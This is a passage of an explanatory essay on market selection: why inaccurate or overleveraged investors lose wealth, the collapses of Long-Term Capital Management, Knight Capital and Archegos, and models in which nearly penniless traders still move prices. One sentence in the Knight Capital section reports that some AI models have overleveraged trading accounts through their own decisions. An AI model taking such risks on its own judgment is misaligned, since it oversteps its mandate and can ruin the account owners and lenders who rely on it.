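The one-year figure requires 500 separate mistakes on 500 stocks whose prices move independently. US stocks tend to move together, which probably explains much of the difference between one year and fifty. Similar companies' stocks move together more closely, so an oil stock moves more like other oil stocks than like retail stocks. Investors also tend to hold similar opinions about similar companies, and someone who overrates one oil company is likely to overrate the others.

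Selection is much slower when an investor makes the same error about related stocks. Suppose the 500 stocks are split evenly among ten industries, with a correlation of 0.4 within an industry and 0.25 between industries, and an investor again makes one-point errors. Her elimination time is 7 years if the errors cancel within each industry, 98 years if she overrates every company in five industries and underrates every company in the other five, and about 1,600 years if she overrates every company.

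An investor may also misjudge only a few stocks. How long she lasts depends much more on the number she misjudges than on the number available to buy. At 32% volatility, an error of about 3.5 points on a single stock gives the 500-year elimination time in Fedyk and Walden's example. An investor who makes that error on eight stocks and is right about the other 492 lasts about 48 years if the correlation between all pairs is 0.25.

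So fifty years is plausible for someone with mistaken views about a few companies or industries, but it is not a fixed property of the US stock market. By the elimination-time yardstick, it corresponds to a growth gap of about 5.9 percentage points a year. Fedyk and Walden say their result is in line with studies of how much individual investors underperform. That is mildly reassuring, although measured losses also include trading costs, which can eliminate even an investor who makes no forecasts.

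### A mistake of 20%

Fedyk and colleagues later studied investors who misjudge the expected returns of many assets and found that such investors severely underperform under general conditions. In the study's calibration, an investor who is wrong by 20% loses almost 95% of his consumption and wealth in about 25 years. If that loss is relative to what an accurate investor would have, his wealth grows about 12 percentage points a year more slowly than the accurate investor's.

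A 20% mistake can have this effect even though it is small and hard to avoid. If a stock's expected return is 8% a year, a 20% mistake means expecting 9.6% or 6.4%. At 32% volatility, an investor would need 400 years of returns on that stock to estimate its average with a standard error of 1.6 points.

But small errors add up across many stocks. In the equal-correlation market from the table, 72 stocks are enough to produce a growth gap of 12 points a year if each error is 1.6 points and the errors cancel. Elimination then takes about 25 years. If all 72 errors point the same way, it takes 613 years. The size of the error on each stock is therefore a poor guide to how long the investor will last, unless one also knows how the errors combine.

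Fedyk and colleagues call investors of this kind "probabilistically unsophisticated." If such an investor estimates each stock's expected return as its average over the past T years and treats the estimate as exact, his errors have the same correlations as the returns themselves, so Σ cancels out of the formula. The growth gap then averages N/(2T), and the elimination time is about 5.9 × T/N years. With fifty years of data, that is 294 years for one stock, as in the one-stock calculation, and about seven months for 500 stocks.

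This investor has used the data honestly, one stock at a time, but he has overlooked that many of the 500 averages will be high or low by luck. Together, the errors in his estimates are enough to imply that he can earn a Sharpe ratio of about 3, while the stock market's ratio has historically been around 0.4. A more sophisticated investor would find that hard to believe and would pull the estimates toward a common value, which removes most of the separate errors. Selection in the multi-stock model is therefore fastest against investors who could have discovered that something was wrong with a fairly simple check.

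Fedyk and colleagues put the welfare loss from the underperformance at about 40% of the economy's total wealth. This presumably reflects how badly the bets distribute consumption. It can't be lost output, because bets only move money between investors. The inaccurate investor takes large risks for no reward and ends up poor, and a dollar he loses usually matters more to him than to the richer investor who gains it. On this view, fast selection causes a substantial welfare loss, even if it improves prices.

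### How large the bets have to be

The multi-stock formula doesn't limit how much investors can bet. When prices are right, the investor with 72 separate errors buys favored stocks worth 7.5 times his wealth and sells short the same amount of disfavored stocks, on top of an ordinary investment in the market. Few lenders would allow that. If his purchases of favored stocks and his short sales are each limited to the amount of his wealth, his elimination time rises from 25 years to 1,380. The growth gap depends on the square of his positions, so cutting them by a factor of 7.5 slows selection by a factor of 56.

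This seems to be the most serious weakness in the argument that selection is fast. Higher risk aversion would also shrink the positions, but it would have to be very high to reduce them to an ordinary size.

If an investor can't borrow or sell short, holding more stocks slows her elimination instead of speeding it up. She has a fixed amount of money, so adding another stock means putting less into the ones she already holds. Suppose she divides her money evenly among k randomly chosen stocks in a large market with the same volatility and correlation as before, while her rival holds the whole market. Her stocks earn the market's return on average, and she falls behind only because she takes risk that she could have diversified away. This lowers her growth rate by 3.84/k percentage points a year. Her elimination time is 77 years if she holds one stock, 383 years if she holds five and about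 1,530 years if she holds twenty.

Data on actual households suggest that most are closer to the slow end. *Down or Out*, a study of investment mistakes, uses records of the wealth and income of Sweden's entire population, broken down by asset. A few households have very poorly diversified portfolios, but diversification mistakes have only a modest cost for most of the population. Most households that own risky assets are diversified enough internationally to achieve a higher Sharpe ratio than the Swedish stock market.

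Someone who invests in an index fund that holds every stock in proportion to its market value makes no bets between companies, whatever she thinks of them. She decides only how much to invest, so only her error about the whole market matters, and the estimates of a century or more apply again. The same is true of professional investors who copy an index. The fast estimates fit investors such as a hedge fund that has separate opinions about hundreds of companies and backs them with borrowed money and short sales. A fund like that could lose most of its wealth within a decade or two through errors that would barely affect a household.

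### Later work on selection with many assets or many traders

Economists have written few direct replies to the multi-stock argument. In related work, Coqueret and Tavin (2019, *Procedural rationality, asset heterogeneity and market selection*) extend an agent-based model of trading to many risky assets. In the equilibrium they study, all assets that investors demand must have the same price returns. An investor who picked the wrong stock could then lose out only on dividends, so adding stocks would probably speed up selection much less than the multi-stock argument implies.

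Iachan, Nenov and Simsek (2015) argue in *The Choice Channel of Financial Innovation* that a wider choice of portfolios also makes investors save more, partly because it lets them speculate. An investor who believes she has found many good bets may therefore save more, which protects her share of wealth. The extra saving could easily outweigh a growth gap of half a point a year, but it could hardly make up for a gap of 12 points.

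A more basic objection is that inaccurate investors can survive as a group. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) compares rational investors, who all hold the same diversified market portfolio, with irrational ones, who each put everything into one randomly chosen asset. The rational investors maximize their individual chances of survival, but because they all hold the same portfolio, an unlikely market downturn eventually bankrupts all of them. Some assets do unusually well in any downturn, and the irrational investors who happen to own them survive, so the irrational group never disappears.

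The result depends on having infinitely many assets to choose from, and a group can survive in this sense while almost all of its members go bankrupt. The downturn that ruins everyone else may also take a very long time to arrive. But De Long's point about groups whose members have separate luck applies to people who pick stocks at random. If a million investors each pick a new stock at random every year, a typical one has an elimination time of 77 years against an index investor. Together, they own roughly the whole index, so their combined wealth keeps pace with it before costs. In the equal-correlation market, this continues for roughly 350 years, until so few of them hold most of the group's money that their luck no longer averages out.

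*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) studies the limiting case, with a continuum of traders (infinitely many, each too small to matter alone) and bounded total output. Such markets can favor lucky traders with incorrect beliefs over skilled traders with accurate ones. Massari finds that selection leads to efficient prices even when the accurate traders don't survive.

Random stock pickers may not distort prices much, because one person's excessive demand for a company offsets another's lack of interest. Mistakes that many people share, such as enthusiasm for the same industry, do move prices. A market with many stocks punishes that enthusiasm faster than general optimism, but in the ten-industry example above it still takes about a century.

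## Overleveraged traders: slow decline and sudden ruin

Traders whose forecasts are right can still fall behind by betting too much on them. An overleveraged trader takes more risk than the growth-optimal portfolio carries, usually by borrowing money. If prices moved smoothly, the trader would fall behind at a steady average rate. But real prices sometimes jump, and lenders can demand repayment at short notice, so the trader may do well for years and then lose everything in a few days.

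### The cost of holding too much

Suppose a trader puts f times her wealth into a stock that returns m a year more than the riskless rate, on average, and has a volatility of s. The logarithm of her wealth then grows faster than a riskless deposit by an average of

fm − ½f²s²

per year. The first term is her reward for holding the stock, and it rises in proportion to her position. The second is the cost of volatility, which rises with the square of her position. Beyond some size, a larger position therefore lowers her growth. The growth-optimal position is m/s² times her wealth.

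Let S be the stock's Sharpe ratio, m/s, and let c be her position as a multiple of the growth-optimal one. Her growth above the riskless rate is then S²(c − ½c²), which peaks at ½S² when c is 1. A growth-optimal trader who saves at the same rate outgrows her by the difference,

½(c − 1)²S².

Li (2022), in *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, derives an equivalent formula for two investors with logarithmic utility who disagree about a stock's Sharpe ratio. The table uses the stock market's historical Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 and a volatility of 16%.

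| Position as a multiple of the growth-optimal one (c) | Stock held per dollar of wealth | Average growth above the riskless rate, per year | Growth gap, per year | Elimination time | Chance of being ahead after 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | 0 points | 8 points | 37 years | 33% |
| 0.5 | $1.25 | 6 points | 2 points | 147 years | 41% |
| 1 | $2.50 | 8 points | 0 | – | – |
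| 1.5 | $3.75 | 6 points | 2 points | 147 years | 41% |
| 2 | $5.00 | 0 points | 8 points | 37 years | 33% |
| 3 | $7.50 | −24 points | 32 points | 9 years | 19% |

A trader who holds twice the growth-optimal position has the same long-run growth rate as someone who leaves all her money in the bank. Her average return exceeds the riskless rate by 32 percentage points, twice the growth-optimal trader's excess return, but volatility reduces her long-run growth by the same 32 points. After five years, she still has about a one-in-three chance of being ahead of the growth-optimal trader. In one case in ten she has more than twice as much money as he does, and an outsider would probably think she was the better investor.

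A position of half the growth-optimal size loses wealth share exactly as fast as one of 1.5 times that size, which partly explains why an optimist can outgrow an accurate trader who is too cautious. In this example, even an investor with all her money in stocks and no debt holds only 0.4 times the growth-optimal position (c = 0.4). She falls behind a growth-optimal investor by 2.9 percentage points a year, which gives an elimination time of about a century.

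A large appetite for risk and a wrong forecast can also produce the same growth gap. A trader at c = 2 holds the same position as a growth-optimal investor who thinks stocks return 12.8 percentage points more than the riskless rate, when the true figure is 6.4. Both fall behind a growth-optimal investor with the correct forecast at the same rate, although only the second has made a forecasting mistake.

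Accurate traders can end up with such positions for several reasons. An investor with a risk aversion of 0.5 instead of 1 chooses c = 2 deliberately. Fund managers who share in gains more than in losses have a reason to take more leverage than they would with their own money. Traders can also overleverage by honest mistake, since even 25 years of data give a standard error of about 0.2 for a Sharpe ratio. If the true ratio is 0.2 and a trader's data show 0.4, she takes twice the growth-optimal position while thinking it is optimal, which lowers her growth by 2 percentage points a year.

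All of this assumes that traders save at the same rate. In Yan's model, the least risk-averse investor takes over a growing economy even though she may well be overleveraged, because her extra saving more than makes up for her worse portfolio.

Positions equally far above and below the growth-optimal size look the same in the table, but the larger ones are much riskier along the way. The chance that a trader's wealth ever falls to a tenth of the value of a riskless deposit that started at the same amount is 0.1% at half the growth-optimal position and 46% at 1.5 times that position. In the smooth model she can always recover from such a loss by trading, but in practice her lenders would probably have closed her account.

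### Disasters that a short record misses

The smooth model also assumes that a trader who is losing money can keep reducing her position, so she never runs out of money. But if prices fall suddenly, she has no time to do that. If she holds five dollars of stock for every dollar of wealth, she loses everything when stocks fall 20% before she can sell.

Falls of that size are rare, but they do happen. In Li's plot of monthly returns from 1950 to 2020 on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, most lie between −5% and 5%, but the index fell roughly 20% in each of the crashes of 2008 and 2020. On September 29, 2008, it fell by more than 8%, enough to ruin anyone holding 12.5 times their wealth in the index.

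Suppose a strategy has a 2% chance each year of being ruined by some event. It has about a 90% chance of surviving five years, an 82% chance of surviving ten and a 67% chance of surviving twenty. Its median life is 34 years. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of safety. It would take about 146 years without the event to establish, at odds of 19 to 1, that the strategy is safe rather than carrying a 2% yearly risk.

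A strategy headed for ruin may also look better until it fails. Suppose a stock has the same average excess return of 6.4 points and the same 16% volatility in ordinary times, but also a 2% yearly chance of suddenly losing 40%. The formula that assumes smooth price changes still gives a position of 2.5 times wealth, and at that size a 40% drop wipes out the trader. Accounting for the possible drop reduces the growth-optimal position to about 1.76 times wealth.

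In years without a disaster, the trader who follows the smooth formula grows his wealth 1.3 percentage points a year faster than the careful trader does. After five years, he has a 54% chance of being ahead, even though his strategy will eventually ruin him.

Li studies how market selection affects investors who disagree about how often disasters happen. Two investors with logarithmic utility and equal patience can trade a stock, a bond and insurance against disasters. One estimates the frequency of disasters accurately. The other, an optimist, underestimates it and sells insurance to the first. The optimist gains a little in each year without a disaster. Each disaster multiplies his wealth, relative to the accurate investor's, by his estimated disaster frequency divided by the true frequency.

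If disasters strike at an average rate of 2% a year and the optimist believes 1%, his relative wealth grows by 1% in each quiet year and halves at every disaster. The losses outweigh the gains so slightly that his elimination time is about 760 years. Li proves that an investor who never learns the true frequency eventually vanishes, whether he is too optimistic or too pessimistic, and even if nobody sells disaster insurance. One who learns it quickly enough survives. Everyone in this model saves at the same rate, so an inaccurate investor can't survive by saving more.

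Larger disagreements produce more abrupt results. In an example from Chen, Joslin and Tran, optimists put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and pessimists at 1.7%. The pessimists will pay up to 13 cents for each dollar of insurance. At that price, selling insurance is profitable on average even if the pessimists are right, and the danger comes from selling too much.

If the pessimists are right, Li's formula with the same two beliefs implies that optimists who start with half the wealth gain on the pessimists by 1.6% in each year without a disaster. The first disaster typically comes after about 41 years, when the optimists own 66% of the wealth, and it leaves them with 10%. The gap in average growth between the two groups implies an elimination time of 92 years, but most of the optimists' loss comes in a single day.

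Another model in Li's thesis, fitted to US data, includes an investor who fears disasters more than the evidence warrants. This investor's share of wealth falls gradually in normal times and rises sharply in disasters. Li finds that even a century of data would give the investor little reason to abandon the fear, and warns against reading much into short-run changes in wealth.

### When lenders want their money back

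None of Li's investors goes bankrupt, and neither does anyone in the coin market. Real traders borrow from lenders who demand collateral, usually called margin, and ask for more when prices move against the borrower.

The trader in the earlier example holds $5 of stock for each dollar of her wealth, having borrowed the other $4. If the stock falls 10%, she has $4.50 of stock and 50 cents of wealth, so her leverage rises from 5 to 9. To get back to 5, she must sell $2 of stock, or 44% of what she has left. If she is a large trader, her selling pushes the price down further and forces her to sell again. Lenders also tend to raise their requirements in turbulent markets, when she is least able to meet them. Even if she was right about the stock's long-run value, she won't gain from a later recovery on the stock she has sold.

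Lenders can also prevent overleverage by refusing to finance it. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) points out that only creditors and trading partners limit a hedge fund's leverage. (A hedge fund is a private investment pool for wealthy people and institutions.) Most of the funds that reported to US regulators in 1998 had assets of less than twice their capital. At least ten sizable funds had assets of more than ten times their capital, and the most leveraged had over thirty times. So lenders seem to have kept most funds to moderate leverage while letting some borrow far more.

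### Long-Term Capital Management

The working group, made up of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators, wrote its report about one of those exceptions, Long-Term Capital Management. The fund opened in early 1994, and its managers were highly regarded in the markets and in financial theory. Many of its trades paired two similar assets whose prices its managers expected to converge. After fees, it returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and a little under 20% in 1997.

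At the end of 1997, the fund returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, leaving $4.8 billion of capital. It apparently did not shrink its positions to match, so its leverage rose. By the end of August 1998, it held more than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. It also had futures with a face value of more than $500 billion and swaps with a face value of more than $750 billion.

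These ratios don't show how overleveraged the fund was, because about 80% of its balance-sheet positions were in the government bonds of rich countries, and many of its positions offset each other. The fund maintained that it was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500. If that investment had a volatility of 16% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the fund would have been at c = 0.4, well below the growth-optimal position. The fund's good record would have implied a higher Sharpe ratio and made its positions look even more cautious.

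On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, and prices that the fund expected to converge moved apart. The fund had spread its money across many countries, but it was making much the same bet in all of them. It lost $1.8 billion in August, or 44% of the capital it had at the end of July. If its volatility had really been 16% a year, that loss would have been more than nine standard deviations from the monthly average.

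Losses continued in September. The fund's positions were too large to sell quickly, and its trading partners demanded as much collateral as they could get. By September 21, the fund was days from default. On September 23, fourteen of the firms it dealt with agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund and control of its operations. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks, but no public money went into the rescue.

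The original owners kept a 10% stake, worth about $400 million at the price the rescuers paid. A dollar invested at the start of 1995 and left in the fund would have been worth about $2.30 three years later and roughly 20 cents after the rescue. Investors avoided losses on the $2.7 billion they received at the end of 1997. John Meriwether, the fund's founder, opened another hedge fund in 1999 and closed it a decade later after heavy losses.

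According to the working group, the fund's lenders accepted minimal information because of the principals' reputation, the fund's record and the profits they hoped to earn from its business. The US General Accounting Office, in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), also found that weak credit controls at banks and brokers had let the fund become too large and too leveraged. The fund's early success therefore weakened lenders' scrutiny, which was the main outside limit on its risk.

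### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about 10% of all trading in listed US stocks in 2011 and 2012. Software, rather than a mistaken theory about prices, put it into enormous positions that nobody had chosen. By contrast, some AI models have overleveraged trading accounts through their own decisions.

In its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, traced the failure to old code. Knight had stopped using one function of its order-routing system in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the part that told the function when an order was complete, without retesting the old code. The function would no longer stop when an order was complete, but the defect did no harm for seven years because nothing ran the function.

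In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the switch for the old function, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked properly and the eighth began sending orders without counting how many shares it had already bought or sold. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails that morning mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

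Over 45 minutes, the system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of long positions in 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion of short positions in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of them. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

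Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones.

Knight's owners bore the loss. Within days, investors rescued the firm with about $400 million in exchange for securities they could convert into most of its stock. In July 2013, its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm. That October, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

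Before August 2012, the defective code on Knight's servers did not affect its profits, so nobody could have discovered the defect by looking at them. A competitor that spent money checking old code would have looked slightly less efficient.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a private firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. After losing about $5.5 billion on Archegos, Credit Suisse commissioned the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which describes in unusual detail how a lender lets leverage build up.

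Archegos had about $500 million in 2012 and $3.9 billion in 2016. Its results then became erratic, with a 40% fall in 2019. Most of its eventual wealth came in a single year. According to the SEC (2022), it grew from about $1.5 billion in March 2020 to more than $36 billion at its peak in March 2021, while its exposure to stocks grew from $10 billion to $160 billion.

Archegos built much of this exposure through swaps, contracts under which a bank pays the client the gains on a stock and the client pays the bank the losses. The client puts down only a deposit. Until 2019, Archegos's deposits at Credit Suisse averaged about 20% of its swap positions. That year, Archegos told the bank that a competitor required less, and Credit Suisse cut the standard deposit to 7.5%, which allowed positions of 13 times the deposit.

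The deposits protecting the bank were also fixed in dollars, so they shrank as a percentage of the positions' value whenever the stocks rose. By September 2020, they averaged 5.9%. Meanwhile, the bank was paying Archegos its gains from rising prices, about $1.1 billion between October and December 2020.

In August 2020, Credit Suisse's own measure of its potential losses from Archegos was more than 25 times the limit. But early the next year, when the bank's risk managers proposed asking for $1 billion more collateral, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." Archegos eventually agreed to post $500 million. Then, between March 11 and March 19, 2021, the bank returned $2.4 billion to Archegos.

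Archegos's exposure peaked at 4.4 times its wealth. This was less than the stock position at c = 2 in the table, but it was concentrated in a few media and technology stocks, and such a portfolio could easily have a volatility of 40%. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the growth-optimal position would then be one times wealth, which would put Archegos at c = 4.4 if all its exposure was in the same direction. That implies an elimination time of about three years, even without any jump in prices. Archegos held some offsetting short positions, so its true c was probably lower, but it was still likely heavily overleveraged.

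Archegos collapsed in five days. On Monday, March 22, the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, announced that it would sell new shares, and its stock began to fall. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, states in *Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced* that on Tuesday Hwang ordered nearly $1 billion of purchases to support the prices of his stocks. On Wednesday, another large holding lost 20%.

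By Thursday evening, Archegos had $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left against $120 billion of exposure, so its leverage had risen to more than 12 even though its positions had shrunk. It asked its banks to hold off while it sold gradually. They refused, and on Friday morning Credit Suisse declared it in default.

Hwang lost his fortune, and the banks together lost more than $10 billion, according to The National's *Archegos' Bill Hwang sentenced to 18 years in prison* (2024). Archegos's employees lost millions of dollars in pay that the firm had required them to leave invested in it. Credit Suisse removed nine executives, penalized 23 people and took back about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*.

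Archegos is an imperfect example of an overleveraged trader with good forecasts. In July 2024, a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation. Prosecutors showed that Archegos had lied to banks about its holdings to get more credit, and had traded to push up the prices of the stocks it owned. So part of its success in 2020 came from its own buying, and it could not have cashed in those gains without pushing prices back down.

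Hwang received an 18-year sentence and an order to repay more than $9 billion. Law360's *USA v. HWANG* reports that the finance chief received eight years and that a cooperating risk director avoided prison. In December 2025, Hwang was still serving his sentence and asking the court to cancel the repayment order. His previous fund, Tiger Asia, had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, and he returned its outside investors' money and kept investing his own under the name Archegos. Credit Suisse kept him as a client throughout.

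### How drift and ruin differ

Drift depends mainly on the size of a trader's positions and has a predictable average speed, while ruin depends on rare events and on how long lenders are willing to wait. Neither has much effect within five years unless the trader is extremely overleveraged. At c = 2, an overleveraged trader who starts with half the wealth typically drifts down to 40% in five years. A strategy would need a yearly chance of ruin of about 13% to be more likely than not to fail within five years.

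These three failures can't be used to estimate an average time to ruin, because they became famous for their size and no official report counts the firms that took similar risks without failing. They do show that a firm's results in earlier years can be a poor guide to its risk of ruin. Drift leaves some trace in a trader's results, though luck can hide it for decades, whereas Knight's defect had no effect on its results until the morning it nearly destroyed the firm.

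In a slow decline, wealth moves from overleveraged traders to those with better-sized positions. In a sudden ruin, much of it goes to whoever happens to be on the other side of the trades, and lenders bear any losses beyond the trader's own wealth. Careless lenders therefore lose money along with careless borrowers, as Credit Suisse did when Archegos collapsed.

As a trader's wealth slowly declines, so does their influence on prices. A trader who is ruined suddenly can move prices most during the forced sales, and then stops affecting them. The people involved may soon return to the markets, as Meriwether and Hwang both did.

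How a group of overleveraged traders loses its wealth depends on whether its members face ruin separately or together. If each trader has a separate 2% yearly chance of ruin, a large group loses about 2% of its wealth a year. This equals the growth gap at c = 1.5, and it takes about 146 years to reduce the group's share of all wealth from half to 5%. If a single event with the same yearly chance would ruin them all, the group typically loses nothing for 34 years and then disappears at once. Long-Term Capital Management was closer to the second case, since other firms using similar risk models suffered unexpectedly large losses in the same weeks.

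## Pessimistic traders who move prices after losing their wealth

Under the market selection hypothesis, inaccurate traders stop distorting prices once they lose their wealth. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) shows that this does not always happen. In one example, a pessimist who owns about 0.1% of all wealth keeps the stock price about 99% below what accurate traders alone would pay. In other markets the paper describes, a moderate optimist survives and the accurate trader is eliminated. The mathematics is sound, but both results depend on a model in which nobody spends anything until a final date. The 99% gap also requires that date to be centuries away.

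### Halving a price with almost no money

A state price is the price today of a dollar that arrives only if one particular outcome occurs. The coin market had two state prices, one for heads and one for tails. Any asset is equivalent to a bundle of such claims, so its price is the sum, over all outcomes, of its payoff in each outcome times that outcome's state price. A state price is high if the outcome is likely, or if people would badly want an extra dollar when it occurs.

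Kogan and colleagues start with a stock that pays a single dividend between 0 and 1. The chance that the dividend falls below any level x is x², so low dividends are less likely than high ones. They measure all prices in units of a bond that pays 1 whatever happens. The stock pays two thirds on average, but it costs only 0.50 when an accurate trader with logarithmic utility owns everything, because she values money most in the outcomes where the stock pays least.

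A second trader now arrives and wants a bundle of claims. If the dividend falls below 0.001, which has a one-in-a-million chance, he wants 99.9% of it. Otherwise, he wants a fixed amount just under 0.001. He needs only about 0.3% of all wealth to buy this bundle, yet the stock price falls from 0.50 to about 0.25. With a lower threshold, he needs even less wealth, and the price still falls by about half.

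The second trader can move prices with so little money because there is hardly any output in the worst outcomes, and a tiny sum buys nearly all of it. That leaves the accurate trader with a thousandth of what she would have had in those outcomes, so she values an extra dollar there a thousand times as much. Those outcomes used to account for 0.1% of the bond's price, and now they account for about half. The stock pays almost nothing in them, so it gains nothing from their higher state prices and loses half its value relative to the bond.

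More generally, when the other traders have logarithmic utility, each dollar spent on claims to an outcome raises that outcome's state price by an amount inversely proportional to its output. If output is a hundredth as large, the same dollar raises the state price a hundred times as much.

Kogan and colleagues chose the second trader's bundle for its effect on the price, so the example proves only that such an effect is possible. They use their main model to examine whether a wrong belief could lead someone to trade this way.

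### A pessimist over 400 years

Two traders each start with half the shares of a stock that pays a single dividend on a final date, and they consume nothing until then. News about the dividend arrives continuously, and the dividend implied by the news so far grows unevenly, like output in the earlier one-stock models. The traders can borrow from and lend to each other by trading a bond that pays 1 on the final date, and prices are again measured in units of this bond.

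The two traders have the same constant risk aversion γ. One knows the average growth rate, and the other gets it wrong by a fixed amount and never learns. Kogan and colleagues write this error as a number η times the squared volatility, so d = ηs² in the earlier notation. η is negative for a pessimist and positive for an optimist.

In their example with logarithmic utility, volatility is 15%, η is −2 and the final date is 400 years away. True growth is 5% a year, but the pessimist thinks it is 0.5%. This 4.5-point error gives a growth gap of 4.5 points a year and an elimination time of 65 years. On the most likely path, the pessimist owns 0.12% of the wealth by year 150.

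The stock price at that point follows from their formula

S = S* × (1 + ξ) / (1 + ξ e^(−ηs²(T−t))).

Here S* is what the price would be if the accurate trader were alone in the market, ξ is the pessimist's wealth divided by the accurate trader's, and T − t is the number of years left. At year 150, ξ is 0.00117 and the exponential term is about 77,000. The price is therefore 1.00117/91 times S*, or 1.1% of what it would be without the pessimist.

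This is easier to understand if we invert the formula, which then gives the number of shares that one bond buys. That number is an average, weighted by wealth, of the numbers in two imaginary markets, one with only accurate traders and one with only pessimists. The two groups disagree by 4.5 points a year, which compounds over the remaining 250 years, so a bond would buy 77,000 times as many shares in the pessimists' market as in the accurate traders'. The pessimists' market therefore accounts for most of the average, even though pessimists hold only 0.12% of the wealth.

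The pessimist's wealth share typically falls to 5% by year 65, but his effect on the price takes much longer to fade. The stock is still 95% too cheap at year 167 and 50% too cheap at year 200. The discount falls to 5% only around year 233, when he owns about 0.003% of the wealth. More generally, Kogan and colleagues prove that for any pessimist with logarithmic utility, if the final date is far enough away, there is a time when he has almost certainly lost nearly all his wealth and the stock is still almost certainly far too cheap.

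The accurate trader already owns nearly all of the stock and has no reason to borrow to buy more, even at such a low price. At year 150, the stock returns about 20 percentage points a year more than the bond, compared with 2.25 points in a market without the pessimist. But its volatility is also higher, at about 45% instead of 15%, because bad news about the dividend makes the pessimist richer and moves the price toward his valuation. At that volatility, the growth-optimal choice is to invest almost exactly her own wealth in the stock.

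The pessimist keeps a third of his wealth in the stock and the rest in bonds. To an outsider, his account would look like that of a small, cautious investor.

### The unlikely outcomes behind the price

Cvitanić and Malamud (2010), in *Price Impact and Portfolio Impact*, work out which outcomes give a nearly penniless trader this influence. Since the bond costs 1, the state prices add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities, which economists call risk-neutral probabilities. They prove that a trader has a lasting effect on the reward for risk exactly when the trader survives, with survival judged by these probabilities instead of the true ones.

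The pessimist at year 150 illustrates the difference. A claim that paid one cent for every percent of output he ends up owning would pay at most a dollar. Under the true probabilities, it would almost certainly pay next to nothing, but its market price would be 99 cents because it pays in full in the outcomes where a dollar is most valuable.

Their theorem, applied to this example, puts the center of those outcomes about seven standard deviations below the expected path. Nearly half of the bond's price at year 150 comes from outcomes with a combined probability of less than one in a trillion, in which output falls to less than a thousandth of its current level over the next 250 years.

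No one has evidence about odds like these, and the figure depends heavily on the assumption that growth follows a normal distribution. It also requires borrowers to repay their bonds in full after such a collapse. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), also in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, get an even stranger result from an earlier version of the model. With η set to −4 and volatility to 18%, they find that the stock's volatility after 100 years is about 90%. By then the pessimist typically has around five trillionths of the wealth, or about $550 in a market worth $100 trillion. It is very hard to believe that anyone with $550 could do this to a real market. The examples show that traders with almost no wealth can have a large effect on prices, but they aren't estimates of how large that effect is in practice.

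The effect is much smaller when the final date is closer. The table shows how much the pessimist from the 400-year example lowers the stock price.

| Years until the stock pays | Pessimist owns 5% of wealth | Pessimist owns 1% | Pessimist owns 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.7% |

Over ten years, the price effect is smaller than the pessimist's share of wealth, even though he disagrees with everyone else by 4.5 points a year. Over thirty years, it is somewhat larger. Someone with 0.1% of the wealth can lower the price by several percent only over a century or more, and few assets have most of their value that far in the future.

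### How optimists can outlast accurate traders

Economists had argued before Kogan and colleagues that inaccurate traders might do well in markets. In the best-known model, from *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989), investors buy assets when young and sell them when old. Two assets pay the same certain dividend, so they ought to be equally safe. But one of them exists in a fixed quantity, and some investors, the "noise traders", misjudge its future price by a random amount. Anyone who buys it must later sell it at a price that depends on the next generation's opinions. The noise traders' changes of opinion are the only source of risk in the market.

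The noise traders' expected return, minus that of accurate investors, is

b − (1 + r)²(b² + v)/(anv).

Here b is the average amount by which noise traders overestimate the asset's future price, v is the variance of their misjudgments, n is the fraction of investors who are noise traders, r is the riskless rate, and a measures everyone's dislike of risk. The first b is a gain because optimists hold more of the risky asset and so collect more of the reward for its risk.

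The rest of the formula has two parts that lower noise traders' relative returns and another that raises them. Optimists bid up the price of what they buy, which gives the b² term, and they tend to buy when other noise traders are buying too, which gives the v beside it. The v in the denominator reflects the risk that noise traders' moods impose on everyone else. Accurate investors respond by betting less against them, so noise traders "create their own space." Pessimists and extreme optimists always earn less than accurate investors, but moderate optimists can earn more if people dislike risk enough.

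De Long and colleagues warn that a higher expected return does not guarantee survival, because a noise trader might have a small chance of enormous wealth and be poor in almost every other case. Blume and Easley add that De Long and colleagues' model can't show whether noise traders survive, because it fixes the supply of noise traders.

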